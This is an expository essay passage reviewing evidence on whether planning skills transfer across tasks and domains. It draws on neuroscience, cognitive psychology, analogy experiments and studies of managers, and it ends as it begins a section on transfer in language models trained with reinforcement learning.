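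If the brain builds tasks from parts, it should be possible to catch it using the same part in two tasks. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, looked for this in two monkeys. The monkeys saw a coloured shape and reported what it was by looking toward one of four corners of the screen. There were three tasks:

| What the monkey judges | Where it should look |
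|---|---|
| Shape | Upper left for a "bunny", lower right for a "tee" |
| Colour | Upper left for green, lower right for red |
| Colour | Upper right for red, lower left for green |

The task in the middle row combines the colour judgement of the task below it with the eye movements of the task above it.

The researchers recorded from about 1,080 neurons in five brain regions. They trained a program to tell from the neurons' activity whether the monkey was seeing red or green in the bottom task, then tested it on the middle task. The program still worked with neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. It can't have been detecting the planned eye movement, because red meant upper right in one task and lower right in the other. This region was representing colour in the same way in both tasks. The colour code carried over less well or not at all in the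 other four regions. The code for eye movements carried over between the top and middle tasks in all five.

The monkeys had to work out from their rewards when the task had changed. When they had been judging shape, the shared colour signal strengthened as they discovered that colour now mattered, and the program's accuracy rose from 64% to 69% (chance was 50%). On each trial, the colour signal preceded and predicted the eye movement, but only along the diagonal that was correct for the task.

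This is direct evidence that a brain can reuse parts, and it is much more detailed than a scan provides. The three tasks were extremely similar, though. They used the same pictures, type of response and reward, and the monkeys had practised them for months. Tafazoli and colleagues accept that researchers still need to test whether sharing parts helps an animal learn a new task.

*Cognitive Control* reviews experiments in which people learned sets of rules and then received instructions for combinations they had never practised. They could respond correctly on the first trial, and patterns of activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex that distinguished a rule in familiar combinations also distinguished it in new ones. This makes learning very efficient, because someone who has learned four rules for what to look at, four for how to judge it and four for how to respond can do 64 tasks. But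 the new tasks combined only familiar rules, and instructions like these would not help someone with a task that used a rule they had never learned.

Monkeys can recombine actions too. *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* describes two monkeys that learned to draw individual strokes and then combined them into new drawings. It reports a code for the strokes in the ventral premotor cortex, another frontal region. The brain may therefore represent the reusable parts of different tasks in more than one region.

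### An afternoon of errands

Experiments like these usually give people one short task at a time, with a clear goal, and tell them when to start and stop. Everyday planning is less structured. In 1991, the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three people with frontal lobe damage from head injuries. According to the summary in *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning*, the three did well on a wide range of conventional executive tests but had marked difficulty with two new tasks that required them to organise their own behaviour and set priorities.

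One of the new tasks was the Multiple Errands Test, in which people carry out a set of errands. According to *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, Shallice and Burgess thought they needed it because conventional tests rarely require anyone to plan for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks. A person can therefore pass those tests and still struggle with daily life.

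The conventional tests may have been too easy to reveal a general loss. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* notes that some researchers explained a similar finding, normal IQ scores after frontal damage, by arguing that the tests of the time measured fluid intelligence poorly. If the conventional tests were too easy, patients who can't organise errands might have lost the same problem-solving ability that Woolgar's puzzles measure.

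Roca, Parr and colleagues tested this in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* by measuring how much of patients' difficulty with executive tests a loss of fluid intelligence could explain. It explained all of their difficulty with card sorting. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, from the same group, reports the same pattern in patients with frontal damage, Parkinson's disease and one form of dementia. But in multitasking tests, where people have to keep a main goal in mind while working on other goals, patients usually still did worse than healthy people after the researchers allowed for fluid intelligence. So the difficulty with errands is probably not just a general loss that easy tests failed to detect.

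Other studies suggest that frontal damage affects additional separate abilities. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people on verbal fluency and the Stroop task, and differences in fluid intelligence didn't explain either result.

This is a serious problem for the idea of a single planning faculty, because a person can apparently keep the ability to solve each problem but lose the ability to organise several of them over an afternoon. Ngo's imagined agent, which performs well over hours but not over weeks, has similar strengths and weaknesses.

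This evidence is less of a problem for the idea that planning skills are general across domains. The patients had difficulty with a type of organisation, and nothing suggests it was limited to shopping. Someone who loses track of errands might also lose track of a series of experiments. The evidence is therefore compatible with two or three planning abilities, each of which works in many domains. Three patients are enough to suggest that one ability can be impaired while another is intact, but not to show how many abilities there are, or whether people use the same ability to organise errands and experiments.

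### Control for a particular purpose

In 2020, the psychologist Sabine Doebel challenged the more basic assumption that executive function is a set of general components. She argued that it is better understood as the use of control for particular goals, which a person's knowledge and values shape. *The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions* describes the wider disagreement between researchers who think executive functions develop as general mechanisms and those who think they operate differently depending on a task's demands.

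Suppose that a four-year-old reliably keeps a friend's birthday present secret but can't stop herself from pressing a button in a laboratory game. On Doebel's view, the difference arises because the girl knows what a surprise is and cares about her friend, while the button means nothing to her. The difference would be odd if self-control were one general capacity.

*A Pragmatic Turn in the Study of Early Executive Functions* makes a related argument about even younger children, based on observations of a child at a nursery from 8 to 17 months of age. It recommends studying the goals children set for themselves in everyday life, because they may not care about the colours, shapes and sizes that researchers ask them to sort by.

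If control were entirely specific to each goal, it would be hard to explain why people who did well on some of Miyake's nine tests tended to do well on others, since the tests had little content in common. It would also be hard to explain the network that Fedorenko and colleagues mapped. But this evidence comes from laboratory tasks with arbitrary rules, and people who are willing to take such rules seriously may do well on all the tasks for that reason alone. A better test would measure how well the same people control themselves while pursuing several goals they already have, such as learning a language, saving money and finishing a garden, and compare them with others who know and care as much about each goal.

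Doebel's argument and Duncan's are also more compatible than they first appear. A general mechanism could assemble each step from whatever the person knows and wants, so it would work well only when the person had relevant knowledge and desires. The girl might use the same brain regions to keep the secret and to play the game, yet be much better at keeping the secret.

### Is the network a planner?

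The brain evidence supports a shared mechanism more strongly than it supports any other kind of generality. The same brain regions are active in one person during very different tasks, and damage to at least some of them impairs the solving of new problems. If Duncan is right, there is also a shared procedure, which is to assemble what the current step needs, carry out that step and move to the next. Findings from monkeys and from studies of new rule combinations support this, but only for short tasks with familiar parts.

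Planning very probably depends on the multiple-demand network, as does almost anything else that takes effort, but this evidence does not justify calling the network a planner. None of the seven tasks that Fedorenko and colleagues used involves making a plan, and the network is more active even when people name the colour of the ink in the word "red", which takes about a second. The network is therefore more like a laptop's processor than a chess program running on the laptop.

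The network also doesn't appear to store people's knowledge of a subject. In Duncan's account, the pieces it assembles come from other brain systems. It could have stopped Hodgkin from drifting onto easier problems, but, like regression, it couldn't have supplied what he needed to know about the squid.

None of these studies tested whether practice at one kind of planning improves another. People who do well on one executive test tend to do well on others, but they might have done so before they practised anything. Only training experiments can settle whether practice transfers, and some researchers have run them on executive function.

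## Whether people transfer problem-solving skills they are taught

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) asked whether getting better at one mental task makes people better at others. They tested people on some tasks, had them practise a related one until they had clearly improved, and then repeated the tests. One group practised marking every word that contained both e and s. Another guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess.

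After one or two thousand guesses, people had become much better at judging rectangles like the ones they had practised on. They improved less with other shapes, and some didn't improve at all. Their skill differed even between neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres, but 3.1 for areas of 42. A single gap like that could be due to chance, but four of the six sets of guesses that the two psychologists analysed had far more large gaps than chance would produce.

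Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that words such as "attention" and "accuracy" each refer to many separate habits, and that practice on one task probably helps with another only where the two share "identical elements". On this view, "planning" could easily refer to many separate habits too.

If skills transfer only between tasks that share elements, how widely a skill transfers depends on what those elements are. Someone who knows what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can compare a triangle with it, which helps only with estimating areas. But someone who discovers that they usually guess too low can add a little to every guess, and that habit might also help with estimating weights or prices. This theory therefore allows for a general planning skill, as long as some elements of planning occur in every domain.

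Singley and Anderson revived the theory in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989) and defined its elements more exactly, as production rules of the form "if this is the goal and this is the situation, do that". The physicist's "if these quantities are known, calculate that one" is an example. A rule can also be as abstract as the subgoal step in means–ends analysis.

Even if planning rules are completely general, already knowing them may not save much time. Suppose a new job requires 100 rules that each take an hour to learn, and five of them are planning rules. Someone who already knows those five still has 95 hours of learning to do.

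### One puzzle in three disguises

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs. In the 1970s, John Hayes and Herbert Simon wrote versions about monsters holding globes. The stories are different, but the puzzle underneath is the same:

| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Move one disc at a time to another peg | Pass one globe at a time to another monster | Change the size of one globe at a time |
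| Only the smallest disc on a peg can move | Only the largest globe a monster holds can move | If globes are the same size, only the largest monster's can change |
| Never put a disc on a smaller one | Never pass a globe to a monster holding a larger one | Never make a globe the same size as a larger monster's globe |

With three discs, each version of the Tower of Hanoi has the same 27 arrangements and the same moves between them, so all versions would be equally hard for a STRIPS planner, but some are harder for people. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) reports that Hayes and Simon found Monster Change took people about twice as long as Monster Move. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) later tried a wider range of versions, and the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original with discs and pegs.

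In the harder versions, people have to hold more in mind to check whether a move is legal. In Monster Change, for instance, they have to imagine a globe at its new size and compare it with another monster's globe.

People solved the puzzles in two phases. At first they moved slowly, made illegal moves and ended up no closer to the goal than when they started. Then they quickly made the last few moves with hardly any mistakes, at about the same speed in every version. In puzzles that needed at least five moves, they typically paused, made two moves, paused again and made three, which suggests that they were now planning with subgoals. For example, if a monster needs the medium globe but is holding the large one, the subgoal is to have somebody take the large one first.

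Kotovsky and Kushmerick think people couldn't plan earlier because they were still struggling to remember the rules. In their computer model, working memory has about five places. An unfamiliar rule takes up three to five of them, leaving little or no room for a subgoal, while a well-practised rule takes up only one. Anderson explained the two phases differently, by comparing the effort of setting subgoals with the effort of choosing whichever move seems to get closest to the goal. On either explanation, someone who knows how to set subgoals may still not do it in an unfamiliar domain.

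Judging transfer by a person's first attempt is risky. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people practised a version of the puzzle in which objects move, then tried one in which they change size. The practice made no difference on the first attempt but clearly helped by the third. How well people could explain the puzzle afterwards was not simply related to how well they did.

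Thorndike and Woodworth had noted that their experiments didn't measure learning speed, so they might have missed this kind of transfer. Still, if people need three attempts to benefit from practice on what is really the same puzzle, they will probably benefit much more slowly, if at all, when the problems also differ in structure.

### The general and the tumour

People sometimes fail to use a solution they have already learned. The best-known demonstration uses a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that a doctor can't operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their combined strength is enough to destroy tissue only where they meet.

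Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, first had people read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined, and any large force would set off the mines. The general splits his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive together. The table shows how many people then found the solution to the tumour problem, including partial versions of it, in three of the experiments:

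| Experiment | Condition | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Story available while solving | No story | 8% |
| | Story and hint | 76% |
| Three stories memorised, one of them relevant | No hint | 20% |
| | Hint | 92% |
| One story memorised | Before the hint | 43% |
| | After the hint | 76% |

Pedone (2001) summarises this work and a 1983 follow-up similarly. About 10% of people solved the problem with no story, about 30% solved it after reading one, and roughly another 50% solved it after a hint.

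In the experiment with three stories, the hint was only that one of them might help, without specifying which one or how. The people who didn't get the hint remembered the general's story just as well, recalling about 34 of its 43 details, compared with 32 for those who did. Everyone in both groups remembered that the roads led out from the fortress like the spokes of a wheel. Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that researchers compare people with and without a hint because, if the hint helps, part of the difficulty lies in retrieving the earlier problem from memory.

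A rough calculation separates noticing the connection from being able to use it. Let q be the share of people who notice the connection without a hint. Suppose that they succeed as often as people with a hint (92%), and that everyone else succeeds as often as people who read no story (8%). Then

0.92q + 0.08(1 − q) = 0.20,

which gives q ≈ 0.14, or about two of the 15 people without a hint. Gick and Holyoak's own estimate, based on what people wrote afterwards, was between one and three. The same calculation for the experiment with a single story gives about one half, though the groups were small and the difference between the two experiments could be chance.

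In one version of the experiment, people spent ten minutes on the tumour problem, read and recalled the story, then returned to the problem. They were no more likely to connect the two than people who had read the story first. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison and again found that the hint helped. The thesis compares noticing an analogy to remembering to do something planned earlier, such as posting a letter on the way home.

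Someone who plans badly in a new domain may know a procedure that would work but not realise that it applies, like Schoenfeld's student with her list of strategies. More practice at the procedure itself wouldn't solve this.

### Good and bad analogies

Transfer can also do harm. People who had read the general's story offered about half as many other ideas for treating the tumour as people who hadn't. Some of those other ideas, such as protecting the healthy tissue, were worth considering.

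In another experiment, people had to work out how the general could take the fortress. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another, 10 later suggested spreading the rays out over time. Only 3 of the other 21 did so. Spreading the rays out doesn't solve the problem, because the healthy tissue receives as much radiation as the tumour. A planner who carries an idea from one domain to another therefore has to check that the reason it worked in the first still holds in the second.

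Teaching people the general principle directly is surprisingly hard. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tried asking people to summarise a single story, stating the principle behind it, and showing a diagram of it. None of these worked particularly well. Giving people two stories with the same principle was more effective. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) found that the better people described what the stories had in common, the more likely they were to solve a new problem. They also note that people use analogies spontaneously much less often when the two problems come from different domains and look different on the surface.

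This is some evidence that varied examples teach a general skill. However, the experiments mostly concern one problem, which becomes easy after a single insight. Gick and Holyoak themselves warned against assuming that the results would hold for problems that need a series of steps. They cite an experiment with two river-crossing puzzles in which the first puzzle helped people with the second only if someone explained how the two corresponded.

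### Is twenty minutes enough?

In *Surfaces and Essences*, Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander object that these experiments are unfair. A participant may have only about 20 minutes to study the first problem, while in everyday life people draw analogies with things they have known for years. A cook who has saved many dinners that were going wrong might see at once how to save a party when the band cancels, even if she would miss the connection between the fortress problem and the tumour problem.

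Research on street sellers suggests that even people with years of practice often don't transfer their skills easily, so lack of familiarity is probably not the only problem. In the early 1980s, Carraher and colleagues posed as customers and bought fruit from five children in a market in Recife, Brazil. The children's sums were right 99% of the time. On a written test with the same sums about a week later, they averaged 74%.

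A larger study, *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, published in *Nature*, covers 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all of them could do complicated sums at work, but they couldn't solve equally hard or easier ones in the abstract form that schools use. The researchers ruled out several simple explanations, such as memorised answers or help from other people. Skills learned in school didn't transfer to market problems either. Among 471 children from nearby schools who had never worked in a market, only 1% could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right.

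One reason may be that the two kinds of sum have less in common than they seem to. When a 12-year-old in Recife was asked the price of ten coconuts at 35 each, he worked out that three cost 105, added 105 for the next three, and kept going until he reached 350. At school, he would have learned to put a zero after the 35. Both methods multiply 35 by 10, but they share hardly any steps.

The Indian children could use some of their skill away from the stall. They solved imaginary market problems and spoken problems about other concrete situations, so they had learned more than a list of prices, but their success depended on how the problem was presented. These studies are about arithmetic, and planning may be different, but they show that even years of practice don't guarantee transfer.

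### Have adults already had the practice?

Another possibility is that general planning skills are real, but adults have practised them so much that a course adds little. Someone who has spent half an hour a day planning since the age of 10 has done about 3,650 hours of it by the age of 30, so a 40-hour course would add about 1%. The same 40 hours could make a large difference in a domain new to them, such as coding or beekeeping.

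This explanation fits the poor results of training, but it is too convenient to accept without a test. If it is right, training should help most with parts of planning that everyday life doesn't exercise, and children should gain more than adults. The first prediction has a little anecdotal support. One teacher of decision theory found that even people with a long-standing interest in rational thinking were very bad at drawing up a simple decision tree, a diagram of choices and their possible results. That part of planning seems to have plenty of room for improvement, though the anecdote doesn't show whether learning it makes people's actual plans better.

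### Arnold's planning course

In 2024, Raymond Arnold described six weeks of work on a course in general planning skills, which he hoped would help people doing research on AI safety. He wanted people to come up with plans ten times better than the ones they had. One of his main ideas was that they should develop several plans they believe in, because this makes it less painful to give up a favourite. He envisaged one or two weeks of teaching, followed by weekly sessions for 6 to 12 months. People would do three-hour exercises in domains as different as possible, then use the same skills on their own plans.

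Teaching one skill through very different examples makes sense given Gick and Holyoak's results with two stories, but Arnold had little evidence yet that the skill would transfer. He reported getting noticeably better at a set of physics puzzles after 40 hours over two weeks, and better at a video game after 30 to 50 hours over several months, but these were the tasks he had practised. He recognised this problem and wanted other people to write test questions in fields he knew nothing about, so that he couldn't end up training people for the test.

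He was also worried because people who had looked through the research gave him the impression that nobody had really managed to raise general intelligence by training, and that the demonstrations of transfer were weak. He suggested that this might be partly because of the tests. IQ tests consist of many short questions, which require little planning. A better test of planning might have questions that each come from a different domain and take a smart person at least an hour. Such a test would be expensive, and until someone runs it, his suggestion only justifies looking further for transfer.

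A critic in the comments doubted that there was much to find. Breaking a skill into subskills, for example, may be useful in many fields, but the critic guessed that about 95% of what people need to do it well is specific to the field. Without that knowledge, the general procedure produces too many options, such as 1,000 possible subgoals with no guide to which are promising. The critic also thought that scientific discoveries owe more to luck and to many people trying different things than to good general principles. Such principles might help people avoid terrible plans, but probably wouldn't make the best planners much better.

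Arnold agreed that this was how science normally works, and was unsure whether he could help the best researchers. But he thought they often knew the general principles and forgot to apply them, for instance by working on an interesting part of a problem instead of the part most likely to make the whole project fail. If so, having someone remind them at the right moment may help them more than a course would. One of his alternative plans was to find and train assistants to work alongside researchers.

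## Whether managerial skill moves between firms

Arnold's course would have given people about a hundred hours of practice at planning, which an executive gets in a few weeks. Managers set subgoals for other people, respond when a supplier fails or a product doesn't sell, and compete for budgets and staff, so their work covers most of the five components. If they have learned a transferable skill, those who change firms should do well at the new one without spending years relearning the job.

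Becker (1964), in *Investment in Human Capital*, distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive in many firms, from specific training, which does so only in the firm that provides it. A hotel manager who learns to read a balance sheet can use that skill in any hotel, but knowing which of her boilers is about to fail helps her only in her current one. A firm has little reason to pay for general training, since a rival could then hire the worker away, so workers tend to pay for it themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn.

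"General" here means general across firms, not across domains. A pastry chef's skills are general in Becker's sense if many bakeries would hire her for them, even if they are no use in surgery. Similarly, even if managers could take all their skill to any firm, it might only be skill at running firms.

### What firms pay for

Murphy and Zabojnik (2006), in *Managerial Capital and the Market for CEOs*, argue that firms were paying chief executives more and hiring more of them from outside because general skill had become more important in the job. Suppose a firm can promote an insider with a general ability of 6 and firm-specific knowledge worth 3, or hire an outsider with a general ability of 8 and no such knowledge. If the two count equally, the insider wins by 9 to 8. If general ability counts double, the outsider wins by 16 to 15. Pay rises too, because other firms can also use the outsider's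 general ability and will bid for it, while they have no use for knowledge specific to another firm.

Data from 1970 to 2000 fit this account. Chief executives hired from outside earned more than those promoted from within, and pay was also higher in industries where outside hiring was common. The pay gap between outsiders and promoted executives was 22% in the 1990s, according to *Why More Companies Look Elsewhere for CEO Talent* in the trade magazine Workforce.

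Custódio, Ferreira and Matos (2012) measured generality more directly in *Generalists versus Specialists*. They scored the résumés of chief executives at 1,500 large American companies from 1993 to 2007 for how general each person's experience was. Executives in the top half earned 19% more than the rest, a difference of nearly a million dollars a year. Pay rose most when a firm replaced a specialist with a generalist from outside.

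Boards also hire across industries. In a study described by the business magazine strategy+business, 312 of the 528 companies that appointed an outsider between 1993 and 2009 chose someone from another sector. Boards evidently believe that much skill transfers between industries.

But pay is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose a specialist and a generalist are each worth $10 million a year to their present firms, but elsewhere the specialist would be worth $4 million and the generalist $9 million. The specialist's firm can keep its executive for a little over $4 million, while the generalist's firm has to pay more than $9 million for the same performance. The Harvard professor Lucian Bebchuk attributes high pay to friendly boards that approve whatever package is put in front of them. And even an honest board sets a new executive's pay by what it expects, before it has seen any results.

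Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019) studied the chief executives of English public hospitals in *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, partly by following those who moved between hospitals. Pay differed between individuals in a way that suggested hospitals saw some as better than others, but the economists found little evidence that any of them affected hospital performance. The executives who moved kept the same job title and stayed within the public hospital system. The result doesn't show that their skills failed to transfer. The average hospital has about 4,500 employees, and perhaps no chief executive can change the performance of such a large organisation much within a few years, in which case good and poor planners would get similar results.

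Patents are a better measure than pay, because an executive can't negotiate for them. *Do general managerial skills spur innovation?* (Custódio, Ferreira and Matos, 2024) reports that firms produce more patents under chief executives with general skills.

### Following executives from firm to firm

Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tracked top managers who changed firms in *Managing With Style*. Studies of this type treat an outcome, such as how much a firm borrows, as a sum:

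outcome = firm's usual level + effect of the year + manager's effect + error.

Suppose firm A usually has debts worth 30% of its assets and firm B 20%. While a certain finance director works at A, its debts are 38% of its assets, and after she moves to B, that firm's debts are 28%. Her effect is the 8 percentage point difference from each firm's usual level. If she had spent her whole career at A, nobody could easily have separated her effect from the firm's own habits.

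Bertrand and Schoar found that manager effects explained a significant part of the differences between firms in investment, finance and organisation. They concluded that managers have styles, and that these styles are related to firm performance. The jobs were fairly similar, as all were senior company posts, but the companies could be in different businesses.

A manager effect doesn't by itself prove that anything moved with the manager. If B's debts had stayed at 20%, the finance director's estimated effect would still be about 4 points, the average of 8 at one firm and 0 at the other. The 2023 replication study *Revisiting managerial “style”* raises a worse problem. It tried to reproduce a leading paper of this kind and got different, usually weaker results. It then repeated the analysis with artificial data that randomly assigned managers to firms where they had never worked, and found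 effects generally as strong as with the real data.

Slow drift could cause this. If a firm's debts rise for five years and then fall for five, anyone listed as its manager in the middle years will look like a heavy borrower, even someone who never worked there.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) challenged the idea of portable styles in another way. A board that wants to cut debt may replace the chief executive to do so, and debt then falls under the new one even though the board made the decision. In *Managers with and without Style*, they therefore looked at departures that the firm had not chosen, such as deaths. Policies did not shift unusually far after these departures, although they should have if every chief executive brought a personal style. They did shift unusually far after departures that the firm had chosen, especially when it probably had many candidates to pick from. The researchers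 think chief executives may cause some of these changes, but that boards expect the changes and choose people accordingly. Fee and colleagues also found no sign that styles followed managers to new employers.

The question is still open. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, again tracked executives across firms and found that individual managers mattered for a firm's exposure to market-wide risks. I'd still be wary of manager effects that nobody has tested against randomly assigned names.

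Style is a poor measure of planning skill, though. An executive who plans well should borrow heavily at a firm with good projects and no cash, and pay off debts at a firm with plenty of cash but few good projects, so the same skill would produce different styles. The studies of exploration had the same weakness, since they mostly recorded how much people explored and not how well.

Which behaviour works also depends on the firm. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* separates chief executives into "leaders", who hold high-level meetings with people from several parts of the firm, and "managers", who meet the heads of core functions individually. Firms that hire leaders do better on average, but the study's estimates suggest this is because too many firms have the wrong type for their needs, not because leaders are better for every firm.

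### General Electric's executives, and heart surgeons

In a 2006 article, *Are Leaders Portable?*, Boris Groysberg, Andrew McLean and Nitin Nohria studied managers' results instead of their style. They followed 20 executives who had left General Electric, a conglomerate famous for training managers, to lead other companies. Investors had high hopes for these executives. According to Workforce, the hiring company's share price jumped immediately in 17 of the 20 cases, and the average gain in market value was $1.1 billion.

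The researchers measured the companies' subsequent abnormal returns, meaning how much better or worse shareholders did than expected given the company's industry, size and volatility. These ranged from more than +60% a year to −30% a year, according to the blog post *Proof That the Right Leader Matters* (2012). The consultancy BTS adds that executives whose new companies needed what they had done before, such as cutting costs or growing a business, produced abnormal returns of 14.1% a year.

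These people kept the same type of job but changed company and often industry, so this is one of the larger changes studied. The result suggests that "running a company" covers several skills, and that someone who is excellent at cutting costs may be ordinary at expansion. But the group was only 20 people, and share prices depend on many things executives don't control. It is also easier to judge which jobs fitted which people once the outcomes are known.

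Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano (2006) studied heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital. According to their abstract, reprinted by Healthcare Economist (2009), a surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done there, but not with the number done at other hospitals.

A cardiac surgeon who operates at two hospitals does the same work at both, but with different nurses, anaesthetists, equipment and local routines. Huckman and Pisano offer preliminary evidence that familiarity with a hospital's assets explains the result. Their finding concerns only the benefit of some extra recent practice, and most of a surgeon's skill obviously carries over to a new hospital. But if the benefit of another few dozen operations can fail to carry over, we have reason to doubt that experience of planning automatically transfers across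 domains.

### Who moves, and when

Anyone who studies people who change jobs has to deal with selection, because neither the people nor the moments are random.

Executives tend to get job offers after doing well, which depends partly on luck. Suppose that skill and luck contribute equally to the differences between executives' results. An executive whose firm beat the average by 20% probably owes about half of that to luck. She should therefore expect her next firm to beat the average by about 10%, even if all her skill transfers. A researcher who saw the drop might wrongly conclude that half her skill was specific to the old firm.

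Luck can also make a new manager look more skilled than they are. Firms often replace a manager after a bad spell, and some bad spells would have ended anyway. *Managers and Productivity in Retail* (Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson, 2023) examined two retail chains and found that in one of them, a store's sales and productivity typically fell before its manager left and recovered once the new one arrived.

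Metcalfe and colleagues also describe a subtler bias. Suppose that half of a chain's managers and half of its stores are good, and that the chain pairs them at random. One pair in four is good on both sides, one is bad on both sides, and two are mixed. Now suppose the chain leaves the good pairs alone and breaks up all the others. An economist can learn only from managers who move, so the good pairs drop out:

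| Manager | Store | Does the manager move? |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | No |
| Good | Bad | Yes |
| Bad | Good | Yes |
| Bad | Bad | Yes |

Among the managers who moved, every good one was in a bad store. The measured correlation between manager and store quality is −0.5, although the true correlation is zero. Metcalfe and colleagues found a negative correlation in both chains. This bias may explain it, or the chains may really have sent good managers to weak stores.

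### Managers chosen by lottery

Random assignment removes these problems. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (2025), Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues brought 555 people into a laboratory at the University of Essex and made 186 of them managers. Each manager led four randomly assigned teams in turn, with two workers per team.

Teams had to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and a team's score was its lowest score among the three types. The manager decided who worked on what and could change this at any time. Only the manager could see the team's score, but the manager couldn't see which type of problem had the lowest score. To find out, the manager had to ask the workers, who could see the score for the type they were working on. Managers also had their own problems to solve, and it was easy to get absorbed in them and forget to ask.

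Everyone had already taken individual tests on the same types of problem, so the researchers could predict each team's score from its members' abilities. They then checked whether certain managers' teams consistently scored above the prediction. A manager whose four teams exceeded it by 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 would have an average effect of 0.25.

Some managers did keep beating it. Having a manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to lift an average team to about the 59th percentile. A manager's results in three rounds also predicted their results in the fourth. The estimates are less certain for the 90 managers the researchers appointed by lottery. Two analyses gave effects of 0.18 and 0.25, and the lower one could easily be due to chance.

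The estimated impact of good managers relative to good workers also changed between versions of the paper, from roughly twice as large in *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (2024) to about equal in the 2025 version.

The other managers got the job because they had said they wanted it. Their teams did about 0.1 standard deviations worse, though this difference might be chance too. Performance correlated at 0.23 with a test of economic decision-making among the lottery managers, but at only 0.10 among the volunteers. The test measures how well people allocate resources when they can't attend to everything. Nearly all real managers are volunteers, so a study of real managers could easily miss an ability that matters.

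Good managers were better at monitoring, motivating people and matching them to tasks. Those one standard deviation above average made about half as many monitoring errors as the others. Monitoring here is a simple form of obstacle spotting, so this is decent evidence that some people are consistently better at it, whoever they work with. But only the teammates and the particular questions changed between rounds, so this is very near transfer. Randomly assigning the same people to run a bakery, a laboratory and a shipping company would be far more informative, but the boards probably wouldn't agree to it.

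To check whether the laboratory scores predicted anything outside the laboratory, the researchers found career records on LinkedIn for 73 of the managers. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher received 0.16 more promotions a year, compared with an average of 0.25. The relationship held after allowing for intelligence, personality, age and gender. This is the most striking result in the study, because a two-hour session of puzzles is so unlike a career. It is a correlation, though, and does not show that practising the puzzles makes anyone better at their job. Promotions, like pay, also depend partly on somebody's opinion, and the researchers counted some moves to a similar job in a richer country as promotions.

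### The same managers in different stores

Weidmann's team also studied a South American grocery chain that regularly rotates its managers. Every store follows the same practices, which makes differences between managers easier to see. The forthcoming journal version of *How do you identify a good manager?* (2026) reports that a manager one standard deviation better raises a store's annual sales by $4.1 million, or 25%.

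That figure is probably too high. The researchers used the same sales records to decide which managers were good and to measure what happened when a good one arrived, so a lucky year could count twice. The decision-making test doesn't have this problem because the managers took it separately. Among the 94 managers in that analysis, those who scored one standard deviation higher performed 0.19 standard deviations better on average. Fluid intelligence had predicted success in the laboratory about as well as decision-making, but it did not predict performance in the stores.

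Metcalfe and colleagues had much more data, from thousands of stores in one American and one British chain. They estimated effects for 3,584 managers and corrected for the noise from observing each one only briefly. Managers accounted for 25% to 35% of the variation in store productivity. Chicago Booth Review's *A Good Boss Can Boost Team Productivity* (2023) compares replacing a poor manager with a strong one to adding a fifth employee to a team of four.

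The share is smaller in other workplaces. Metcalfe and colleagues cite studies in which managers explain about 9% of the variation between Italian social security offices and 7% of the variation in car factories. They suggest that shop managers have more ways to affect results. A manager who moved from a shop to a car factory might therefore seem less skilled only because she had less influence over results.

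Store managers who got more out of their staff also used less energy, after the economists adjusted for factors such as weather and store size. Managing staff and saving energy are different problems, so this suggests the skill has some breadth within the job. It also seems to hold up when conditions change. Metcalfe and colleagues rated managers using only data from before the Covid-19 pandemic, and those with high ratings did better than average during it. The ratings and the later results came from different years, so a single lucky year can't explain both, as it might for the 25% figure.

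All these moves were between stores of the same chain, with the same products, suppliers and rules, so they are examples of near transfer and mostly show that some people are reliably better at the job than others. Managers whose stores had suffered more disruptions before the pandemic, through no fault of their own, were better at limiting the damage from it, and the weakest managers seemed to gain the most from the earlier experience. Practice with one type of trouble apparently helped with another. The managers may have learned how to replan, or they may have learned practical details such as which driver to phone when a delivery doesn't arrive.

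## Whether language models transfer what reinforcement learning teaches

Researchers can save a copy of a language model before they train it, which they can't do with a store manager before she lives through disruptions. They train the model on domain A, then test both it and the saved copy on domain B. If the copy scores 30% and the trained model scores 45%, the training on A probably caused the improvement, since nothing else changed.

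Two things can spoil this test. First, the model's pretraining, when it learned to predict a huge collection of text, may have included material from domain B. Suppose a model does better at chemistry after training on algebra. If its pretraining text included thousands of worked chemistry problems, a little practice at careful work of any kind might have been enough to raise its score. The same training might not help in a domain that few people have written about.

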